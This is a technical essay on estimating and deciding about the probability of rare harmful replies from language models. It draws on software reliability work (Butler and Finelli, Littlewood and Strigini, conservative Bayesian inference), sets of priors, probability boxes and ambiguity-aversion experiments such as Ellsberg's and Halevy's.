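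The argument is sound for a final decision, as long as it uses the probability of the consequence that matters. If a company can cope with nine harmful replies in 1,000 uses but not ten, the relevant probability is that of ten or more, which is the 7.1% from the previous section. The evaluator needs the whole posterior to calculate it.

Many decisions about language models can also be revised. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after the first harmful reply, so early use provides further evidence, though it puts users at risk. That company has reason to consider how quickly its estimate might change after release. A company that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies, so it has to learn what it can before release.

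When an evaluator publishes results for other people, those readers have different thresholds for accepting the model, because the consequences of accepting it or testing it further differ for each of them. Stating an interval for p takes one line, and the evaluator can rarely be sure that no reader will find it useful.

### Two acceptance rules for one limit

Suppose a company will accept a model only if p is at most one in 1,000, and an evaluator starts with a uniform prior and sees no occurrences. The evaluator could accept the model once the posterior mean of p falls to that limit. After n draws with no occurrences, the mean is 1/(n + 2), so this takes 998 draws. The probability that p exceeds the limit is then 0.999^999, or about 37%.

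A stricter rule is to accept the model once that chance has fallen to 5%. Solving 0.999^(n+1) = 0.05 and rounding up gives n = 2,994 draws, at which point the mean is about a third of the limit.

| True p | Chance of 998 clean draws | Chance of 2,994 clean draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 74.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 500 | 13.6% | 0.25% |

The stricter rule rejects nearly all models with twice the permitted rate. But like the earlier 299-draw test for a 1% limit, it also rejects about a quarter of models with a tenth of the permitted rate.

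The mean rule suits losses proportional to the number of harmful replies. If a harmless reply earns £1 and a harmful one loses £999, the average profit per reply is 1 − 1,000 × p pounds, which is positive exactly when p is below one in 1,000. After 999 clean draws, accepting the model is profitable on average despite the 37% chance that p is above that threshold, because the gains at low values of p outweigh the losses at high ones.

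The 5% rule suits a loss that depends only on whether p is above the limit, such as a fixed penalty in a contract. Let A be the loss from accepting a model that exceeds the limit and B the loss from rejecting one that meets it. Accepting is better when the chance that p exceeds the limit is below B / (A + B). A 5% threshold therefore means that A is 19 times B. Accepting when that chance is 37% would make sense under such a contract only if A were at most 1.7 times B.

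Neither rule suits a company that a single harmful reply would ruin. Even after 2,994 clean draws, the chance of at least one harmful reply in the next 1,000 uses is 25%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 18,999 clean draws.

The rules can also allow for occurrences during the test. With one occurrence, the mean rule needs 1,998 draws and the 5% rule about 4,740. But Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, note that buyers of safety-critical software commonly demand that every known fault be removed, so a failure in testing leads to a repair. If a language model is repaired by retraining, p changes, so the evaluator cannot simply add the earlier draws to the new count.

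### Why sampling alone cannot establish very low limits

The rule of three implies that showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a billion takes about three billion draws without a failure. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

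Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. They add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

A language model for occasional specialist use could resemble the slow system, but a popular one does not. At a million requests a day, real use exceeds a test of 300,000 draws in just over seven hours.

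Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug was removed and 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the level needed for aircraft. Even on the optimistic assumption that this trend would continue, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take 340,000 years.

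In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude from a Bayesian analysis that anyone who claims a very low failure rate must have believed the rate was close to that before testing. For example, an assessor essentially has to start with the belief that the median time to failure is a million hours to conclude this from 1,000 hours of operation without a failure.

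Littlewood and Strigini suggest that such a belief could come, for example, from the record of similar products. If all n earlier products from the same process met the requirement, and the assessor started with a uniform prior for the process's success rate, the chance that the next one also meets it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For a language-model developer with ten successes, that chance is 92%. This would be useful support for a modest claim, but it leaves an 8% chance that the new model misses the requirement. It also assumes that the new model is like the old ones, which is doubtful when each release has new abilities. Littlewood and Strigini expect that combining such a record with failure-free tests would help only a little more.

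Computing has become much cheaper since then. In 2011 the same writers agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate far more tests. But they warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the judge are trustworthy.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the judge cannot recognise the harmful behaviour at all, and has a uniform prior for p. A working judge would then have only a 1 in 2,995 chance of passing 2,994 draws in a row, while a blind judge would pass any number. After such a run, the chance that the judge is blind is 97%. If the evaluator had instead given even odds to p being practically zero, that chance would be only 2%, because a clean run would be unsurprising even with a working judge. In either case, the evaluator can resolve much of the doubt with little extra work by mixing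 some replies already known to be harmful into the draws.

Littlewood and Strigini say that the highest reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although other writers had credited them with one. As an alternative, their 1993 paper describes designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. For a language model, that could mean requiring a person to approve any action that cannot be undone.

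### Conservative Bayesian inference

An evaluator may have good reasons to expect a low p but be unable to justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of the prior, then finds the worst result that any complete prior consistent with that part would give.

The idea has roots in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a failure probability of one in 10,000. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability claim, and the regulators accepted that figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some of the reasoning was that people who were reasonably confident of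 one in 10,000 could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an evaluator is willing to say only that p is at most y with probability 1 − x. The worst distribution that fits puts probability 1 − x on p = y and probability x on p = 1. Its mean is

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

Someone who believes that p is at most one in 10,000 would have to be 99.91% sure of it to treat one in 1,000 as a safe value for the next use. At 99% confidence, the worst-case mean is above 1% however small the bound y is.

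Clean draws lower the worst-case mean quickly, since even one rules out p = 1. Suppose the evaluator is 99% sure that p is at most 0.05%. The worst-case mean is 1.05% before any tests and 0.057% after 50 clean draws, when the worst distribution puts the remaining 1% of the initial probability at a p of about 2%. Fifty clean draws therefore satisfy the mean rule for a limit of one in 1,000, compared with 998 from a uniform prior. Fewer draws are needed entirely because of the initial 99% confidence, which the evaluator still has to justify.

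This worst-case mean never falls below 0.05%, however many clean draws follow, because the worst distribution assigns no probability to lower values. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an expert might also give some probability to the software being perfect. That can be reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness, but not for a language model under full sampling, which gives every possible output a positive probability. The evaluator could instead state a probability for some much smaller value of p, but Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at judging such extremes.

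The worst-case failure probability for one use also doesn't give the worst case for many uses. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure, before any tests, that the failure rate p is at most 0.05%. Treating the worst-case mean of 1.05% as a fixed rate gives a 0.003% chance of 1,000 clean uses. The correct worst case is 0.99 × 0.9995^1000, or 60%. As with collapse, the shortcut understates the chance of a clean record but doesn't overstate the chance of every larger number of failures. The evaluator has to find the worst distribution separately for each quantity.

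*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies the method to the chance that a system survives a number of future uses. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the same method to tests whose results may depend on each other, as a language model's draws could if they shared memory or files.

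### What a report must contain

Bishop and colleagues list questions about Sizewell B that had no clear answers, including how confident the assessor was in the accepted figure and how confident the regulator needed to be. A reader of a language-model evaluation can answer such questions, and repeat the decision with different costs, only if the report contains enough information. The examples here are for 300 clean draws and 1,000 planned uses:

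| Item | Example | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for each prompt, and the stopping plan | 0 occurrences in 300 draws, with the number fixed in advance | Apply a different prior or calculate a confidence bound |
| Settings | Model version, full prompt, temperature, tools and filters | Check that p describes the intended use |
| Judge | Version, instructions, cut-off and measured error rates | Correct the counts |
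| Prior, with reasons | Uniform, because no similar model had been tested | Separate the evidence from the assumptions |
| Interval for p | 95% upper bound of 0.99% | Compare p with a limit |
| Forecast for one use | 0.33% | Decide about a single reply, or calculate an expected count |
| Forecast for the planned uses | 77% chance of at least 1 occurrence, 7.1% chance of at least 10 | Decide when losses are not proportional to the count |

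A reader who prefers another prior can apply it to the counts, and one who plans 10,000 uses instead of 1,000 can recalculate the chance of at least one occurrence as 97%. Neither could do this if the report included only the 0.33%. They also couldn't tell whether that figure came from 300 draws or 300,000, so they couldn't judge whether 500 more draws would be worth £100.

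## When no single distribution over the probability can be defended

When a test produces no harmful replies at all, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer.

### Three priors after 300 clean draws

Suppose an evaluator has seen 300 clean draws and is considering three priors: the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior, and a "half-zero" prior that gives half its weight to p = 0 and spreads the other half evenly between 0 and 1. The half-zero prior suits someone who thinks training may have removed the behaviour completely. Under full sampling, p is never exactly zero, but replacing the zero with one in a trillion would give practically the same results.

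A model with p = 0 always passes 300 draws, while a model whose p comes from the uniform half passes with an average probability of 1/301. Bayes' rule therefore reduces the weight on the uniform half from 1/2 to 1/302. If p comes from that half, the next draw shows the behaviour with probability 1/302, so the predictive probability is 1/302 × 1/302, or about 0.000011.

| Prior | Behaviour on the next draw | At least one occurrence in 1,000 uses | Probability of 300 clean draws, before sampling |
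|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33% | 77% | 0.33% |
| Jeffreys | 0.17% | 52% | 3.3% |
| Half-zero | 0.0011% | 0.25% | 50% |

The last column shows that the clean run was 151 times as probable under the half-zero prior as under the uniform prior. This doesn't settle which prior to use, because the run would have been about as probable under any prior with a lot of weight on very small values of p. If the evaluator moves the weight at p = 0 to p = 0.0001, the probability of 300 clean draws barely changes, from 50% to 49%. But the predictive probability rises tenfold to 0.011%, and the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 uses rises from 0.25% to 9.7%.

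The draws cannot separate these two priors because a model with a p of 0.0001 produces 300 clean draws 97% of the time, almost as often as a model that never shows the behaviour. Shifting the odds between p = 0 and p = 0.0001 by a factor of 20 would take about 30,000 clean draws.

Averaging the priors gives a single predictive probability, but it depends on the weights. Equal weights on the three priors in the table give 0.013%. Giving the half-zero prior 1% of the weight and splitting the rest equally between the other two gives 0.14%.

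### Working with a set of priors

Some statisticians and philosophers would keep all the priors that the evaluator cannot rule out. Each prior gives a predictive probability, and the lowest and highest of these are called the lower and upper probabilities. For the three priors in the table, they are 0.0011% and 0.33%.

The company from the previous section could use the model 1,000 times, at a loss of £1,000 per harmful reply, or pay its staff £2,000 for the same work. The expected loss from using the model is £3,311 under the uniform prior, £1,661 under the Jeffreys prior and £11 under the half-zero prior. The interval from £11 to £3,311 includes £2,000, so it does not determine whether the company should use the model or the staff.

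Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, surveys several rules for choosing with a set of priors, and they give this company different advice:

- Maximin expected utility judges each action by its worst expected result in the set. It favours the staff.
- The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. It favours the model if the weight on the worst is below about 60%.
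- The unanimity rule prefers one action to another only if every prior in the set agrees. It gives no recommendation here.

More testing might produce agreement, because all three priors would favour the model after 499 clean draws in total. The extra 199 draws would cost about £40 at 20p each. The chance that all 199 are clean is 60% under the uniform prior, 78% under the Jeffreys prior and 99.9% under the half-zero prior.

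The evaluator still has to judge which priors to include in the set. For example, the set could contain every Beta(a, b) prior with a + b = 2. Before any draws, the predictive probability could then be almost anything between 0 and 1. After 300 clean draws it is between 0 and 0.66%, and it takes 999 clean draws for every prior in the set to favour the model. A set of every possible prior would be useless, because it would include priors that put all their probability on p = 0.9, which no number of clean draws could change.

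Hill describes another difficulty with the maximin rule. If two people have the same utilities and both follow the rule, the one with the larger set is more averse to uncertainty. A large set may therefore reflect weak evidence, a cautious temperament or both. This is awkward when one group supplies the facts and another supplies the values, as with climate scientists and the public, or an evaluator and a company.

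### Intervals and probability boxes

Engineers often use ordinary probability for the aleatory part of a problem and an interval for the epistemic part. Roy and Balch, in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, call an interval the weakest statement of knowledge about an input. It gives the possible values but not how likely each one is.

Combining the two produces a probability box, or p-box. A cumulative distribution is a curve that gives, for every number, the chance that the outcome is no higher than that number. A p-box sets a lower and an upper limit on this curve, and the true curve can lie anywhere between them.

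For the running example, the evaluator could take p to be anywhere from 0 to 0.99%, the exact 95% confidence bound after 300 clean draws. For each value of p, the number of harmful replies in 1,000 uses follows the binomial formula. The lowest and highest results are:

| Harmful replies in 1,000 uses | Posterior from the uniform prior | p anywhere from 0 to 0.99% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 76.9% | 0 to 99.995% |
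| At least 10 | 7.1% | 0 to 53% |
| At least 20 | 0.5% | 0 to 0.3% |

The interval for p supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that p is below 1%. But it doesn't determine what the company should choose, because the expected loss could be anywhere from £0 to about £9,900.

The last row of the table shows a danger in treating a 95% confidence interval as if it contained every possible value of p. The uniform prior gives a 0.5% chance of 20 or more harmful replies, which is above the interval's supposed maximum of 0.3%. The posterior has a 5% chance that p is higher than 0.99%, and those values, which the interval leaves out, account for much of the risk of very large counts.

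*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* shows how quickly intervals can widen. In its example, a structure fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. Both follow bell curves. The load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and the strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the failure probability is 0.27%. If each mean could be up to 10% higher or lower, and each standard deviation up to 1 higher or lower, the failure probability could be anywhere from about 0.005% to 2.8%. Dropping the assumption of bell curves makes the range slightly wider.

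The paper considers such a range too wide to be meaningful for general analysis. A wide interval may be acceptable when only the upper bound matters, as in checking an existing structure, but designing a new structure around the upper bound can be wastefully cautious. Unlike a prior, an interval also has no built-in method for updating on new data. For critical decisions, the paper recommends trying several methods and gathering more information if they lead to different choices.

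### A warning about nested simulation

Analysts often run the two-layer model from earlier as a simulation with two loops, drawing the epistemic quantities in the outer loop and the aleatory ones in the inner loop. Each pass through the outer loop gives one estimate of the failure probability, and they may report the spread of these estimates as confidence bounds.

Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, warn that this spread can be misleading. Their example is a pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through the wall. The starting time and growth rate are random, with known distributions. The probability of a leak within 60 years is then fixed at 0.96, and the only uncertainty about it comes from the limited number of simulations.

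An analyst could still call either the starting time or the growth rate "epistemic" and move it to the outer loop. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* compares the two choices and finds the same mean but very different bounds. The bounds show how sensitive the result is to whichever variable is in the outer loop, not how well anyone knows the probability. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) makes the same argument.

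An evaluator could make the same mistake with the earlier search tool, which returns one of two pages at random. The model complies at a rate of 0.20 after one page and 0.02 after the other, so p is their average, exactly 0.11. A simulation that picks the page in the outer loop would produce a range from 0.02 to 0.20, although nothing about p is uncertain. The range would reflect real uncertainty about p only if the tool had stored one page for all requests and the evaluator did not know which.

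Too few inner trials can also create a false spread. If p is known to be 1% and each inner loop simulates 100 replies, about 98% of the estimates will fall between 0 and 3%. The two loops work properly when the outer loop draws p from a real second-order distribution and the inner loop simulates enough replies to keep simulation error small.

### Ellsberg's urns

People who cannot settle on one second-order distribution can use intervals or sets of priors. But even people who can settle on one may refuse to average it into a single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this with two urns like those in the first section, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with unknown proportions.

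Many people would rather bet on black from the known urn than from the unknown one, and would also rather bet on red from the known urn. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. The first implies that black has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for red, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. It violates the sure-thing principle, a standard axiom of expected utility, which requires people to ignore cases where two options give the same result. If the balls drawn from the two urns have the same colour, a bet on a given colour has the same result with either urn. If they have different colours, a bet on black from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on red from the unknown urn wins. So under the principle, someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black should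 prefer the unknown urn when betting on red.

Hill notes that people are not always averse to ambiguity. With ten possible colours instead of two, they tend to prefer the urn whose mix is unknown. People may therefore treat ambiguity about a rare behaviour differently from ambiguity about an even chance.

### Halevy's experiment

A second-order distribution is like a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. For model B, which either always or never shows a behaviour, the first stage determines p and the second determines the reply. Someone who multiplies the probabilities and cares only about the final chances *reduces* the two-stage lottery to one stage.

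Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether people who do this are also indifferent to ambiguity. Each participant saw four urns of ten balls, all red or black:

| Urn | Number of red balls | Comparable language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Model A, with p known to be 0.5 |
| 2 | Unknown | A model nobody has tested |
| 3 | Any number from 0 to 10, equally likely | A model with a uniform prior |
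| 4 | 0 or 10, equally likely | Model B |

Participants chose a colour to bet on for each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer generated a random offer. If the offer was above the stated price, the participant sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise kept it. Under standard assumptions, this procedure gives participants a reason to state their true price.

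The first round had 104 participants and a prize of two Canadian dollars per urn, and the second had 38 participants and a prize of 20 dollars. Halevy classified people as neutral to ambiguity if they gave the same price for urns 1 and 2, and as reducing lotteries if they gave the same price for urns 1, 3 and 4.

| | Reduced lotteries | Did not reduce lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to ambiguity | 22 | 6 |
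| Not neutral | 1 | 113 |

If the two traits were unrelated, only four or five people would have shown both. But both tests require exactly equal prices, so someone who set prices carelessly would fail both. This could explain part of the association.

Halevy and Ozdenoren (2022), in *Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries*, list several replications, including one with a representative sample of Americans. But *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk* found a much weaker link. Most of its ambiguity-neutral participants did not reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who did were not ambiguity-neutral. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), which tested students and policy makers, found a much stronger association when the first-stage probabilities were subjective, as an evaluator's beliefs about p usually are, than when they were objective.

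These experiments describe how people choose without establishing how they should. If failing to reduce a lottery is an arithmetic mistake, ambiguity aversion may be one too. But Halevy and Ozdenoren leave open the possibility that good reasons for disliking ambiguity explain why people don't reduce lotteries.

### The smooth ambiguity formula

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A smooth model of decision making under ambiguity*, give a formula for choices that do not reduce the two stages. The value of an action a is

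V(a) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(a)])]

Here π is a candidate probability distribution over outcomes, u is the utility of an outcome, and μ is the person's second-order distribution over the candidates. The person calculates the expected utility of the action for each π, applies the increasing function φ to each result, and then averages the results, weighted by μ. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, so that a gain raises it less than an equal loss lowers it, the person is averse to ambiguity.

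Suppose a harmless reply has a utility of 1, a harmful one has a utility of 0, and φ is the square root. Models A and B both have a predictive probability of 0.5. Model A has a value of √0.5, or about 0.71, while model B's is ½ · √1 + ½ · √0, or 0.5. Since √0.25 is also 0.5, this person would value B the same as a model known to give harmless replies 25% of the time.

A more sharply curved φ lowers B's value further. With the tenth root as φ, B is no better than a model that gives harmless replies one time in 1,024. Klibanoff and colleagues show that maximin, in which only the worst candidate counts, is the limiting case as the curvature increases.

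The formula can also change a decision about models that the evaluator has tested. The model with no occurrences in 300 draws and the one with 1,000 in 300,000 both have an expected loss of about £3,300 over 1,000 uses. If φ penalises the square of the expected loss at each value of p, the well-tested model is as bad as a certain loss of £3,338, and the barely tested one is as bad as a certain loss of £4,675. If staff would cost £4,000, this company would use the well-tested model but not the barely tested one, although both have an expected loss below £4,000.

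Klibanoff and colleagues consider it a major advantage that their model separates belief, μ, from attitude to ambiguity, φ. An evaluator could publish μ and let each reader apply their own φ. Epstein challenged the model in 2010 with new thought experiments, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* claims that the model can handle them. But the formula doesn't help an evaluator choose between the uniform, Jeffreys and half-zero priors, because it takes μ as given.

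### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that ambiguity aversion conflicts with the axioms of expected utility. In *Classical Subjective Expected Utility*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012) start from Savage's axioms and assume that the decision-maker knows which probability models are possible. They prove that the decision-maker then averages expected utility over those models, and that a single predictive distribution over the observations leads to the same choices. For repeated draws, that distribution must cover whole sequences.

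Ambiguity aversion can also lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads and a model's reply is harmful, or if the coin lands tails and the reply is harmless. Whatever p is, the ticket has a 50% chance of paying out, so someone who follows the maximin rule would pay 49p for it. The coin then lands before the model replies, so the payout now depends only on whether the reply is harmful. If the buyer's set of priors allows any predictive probability from 0 to 1, the ticket's worst-case expected value is now zero, however the coin landed. They would sell it for a penny and lose 48p for certain.

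A person who sees this coming could refuse the first trade or promise to keep the ticket, but would then have to consider more than the worst case at each step. Hill calls such arguments about sequences of choices the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics. Some critics accept that their rules have this weakness but think their better treatment of evidence outweighs it.

Bayesians can also explain much of the apparent ambiguity aversion as ordinary risk aversion. Halevy describes a suggestion that people learn to avoid unknown odds because real choices usually involve several related draws. Suppose someone bets on one colour for two draws from the same urn, replacing the ball in between:

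| Urn | Win both | Win one | Win neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (five red balls) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 (any number from 0 to 10) | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 (0 or 10) | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The average winnings are the same, but the spread is larger for urn 3 than for urn 1, and larger still for urn 4. Anyone who dislikes risk should therefore prefer urn 1, then 3, then 4. People may apply the same rule out of habit to a single draw, where it no longer makes sense.

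The company choosing between the well-tested and barely tested models doesn't need ambiguity aversion either. Suppose it uses ordinary expected utility and penalises the square of its actual total loss. It would then consider 1,000 uses of the well-tested model as bad as a certain loss of £3,804, and 1,000 uses of the barely tested model as bad as a certain loss of £5,015. If staff cost £4,000, it would prefer the well-tested model to staff and staff to the barely tested model, just like the company that used the smooth formula.

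Ordinary expected utility also accounts for learning, as with the green gambling machine. The two theories clearly differ when a company will use only one reply and learn nothing useful from it. An ambiguity-averse company could still prefer model A to model B, while an expected-utility company would be indifferent.

### When the evidence is too thin for one prior

The critics' best argument is about belief rather than choice. Hill traces it to Keynes, who wrote in 1921 about a similar pair of urns with black and white balls. Keynes argued that the probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but that the evidence for this has more weight in the case of the known urn. A Bayesian can represent the difference, because beliefs about the unknown urn would change more after a few draws. But the difference doesn't affect the expected utility of a single bet. The critics think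 it should matter even then, and that nobody with so little evidence is justified in choosing an exact probability.

Bayesians can answer that a company has to use either the model or its staff, even when the decision rule makes no recommendation. But the company can choose without the evaluator claiming a precise belief. It could pick the staff out of caution while the evaluator reports that the evidence supports either option.

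How thin the evidence is depends on the question. For the company's original choice, the three priors give different answers after 300 clean draws, but another £40 of testing could resolve the difference. If a regulator instead asks whether p is at most one in a million, the probability that it is, after the same 300 draws, is 0.03% under the uniform prior, 2% under the Jeffreys prior and 99.7% under the half-zero prior. Establishing that limit at 95% confidence from sampling alone would take about three million clean draws, or £600,000 at 20p each. Without that much testing, or other evidence such as an analysis of the weights, any single probability would mostly reflect the evaluator's choice of prior.
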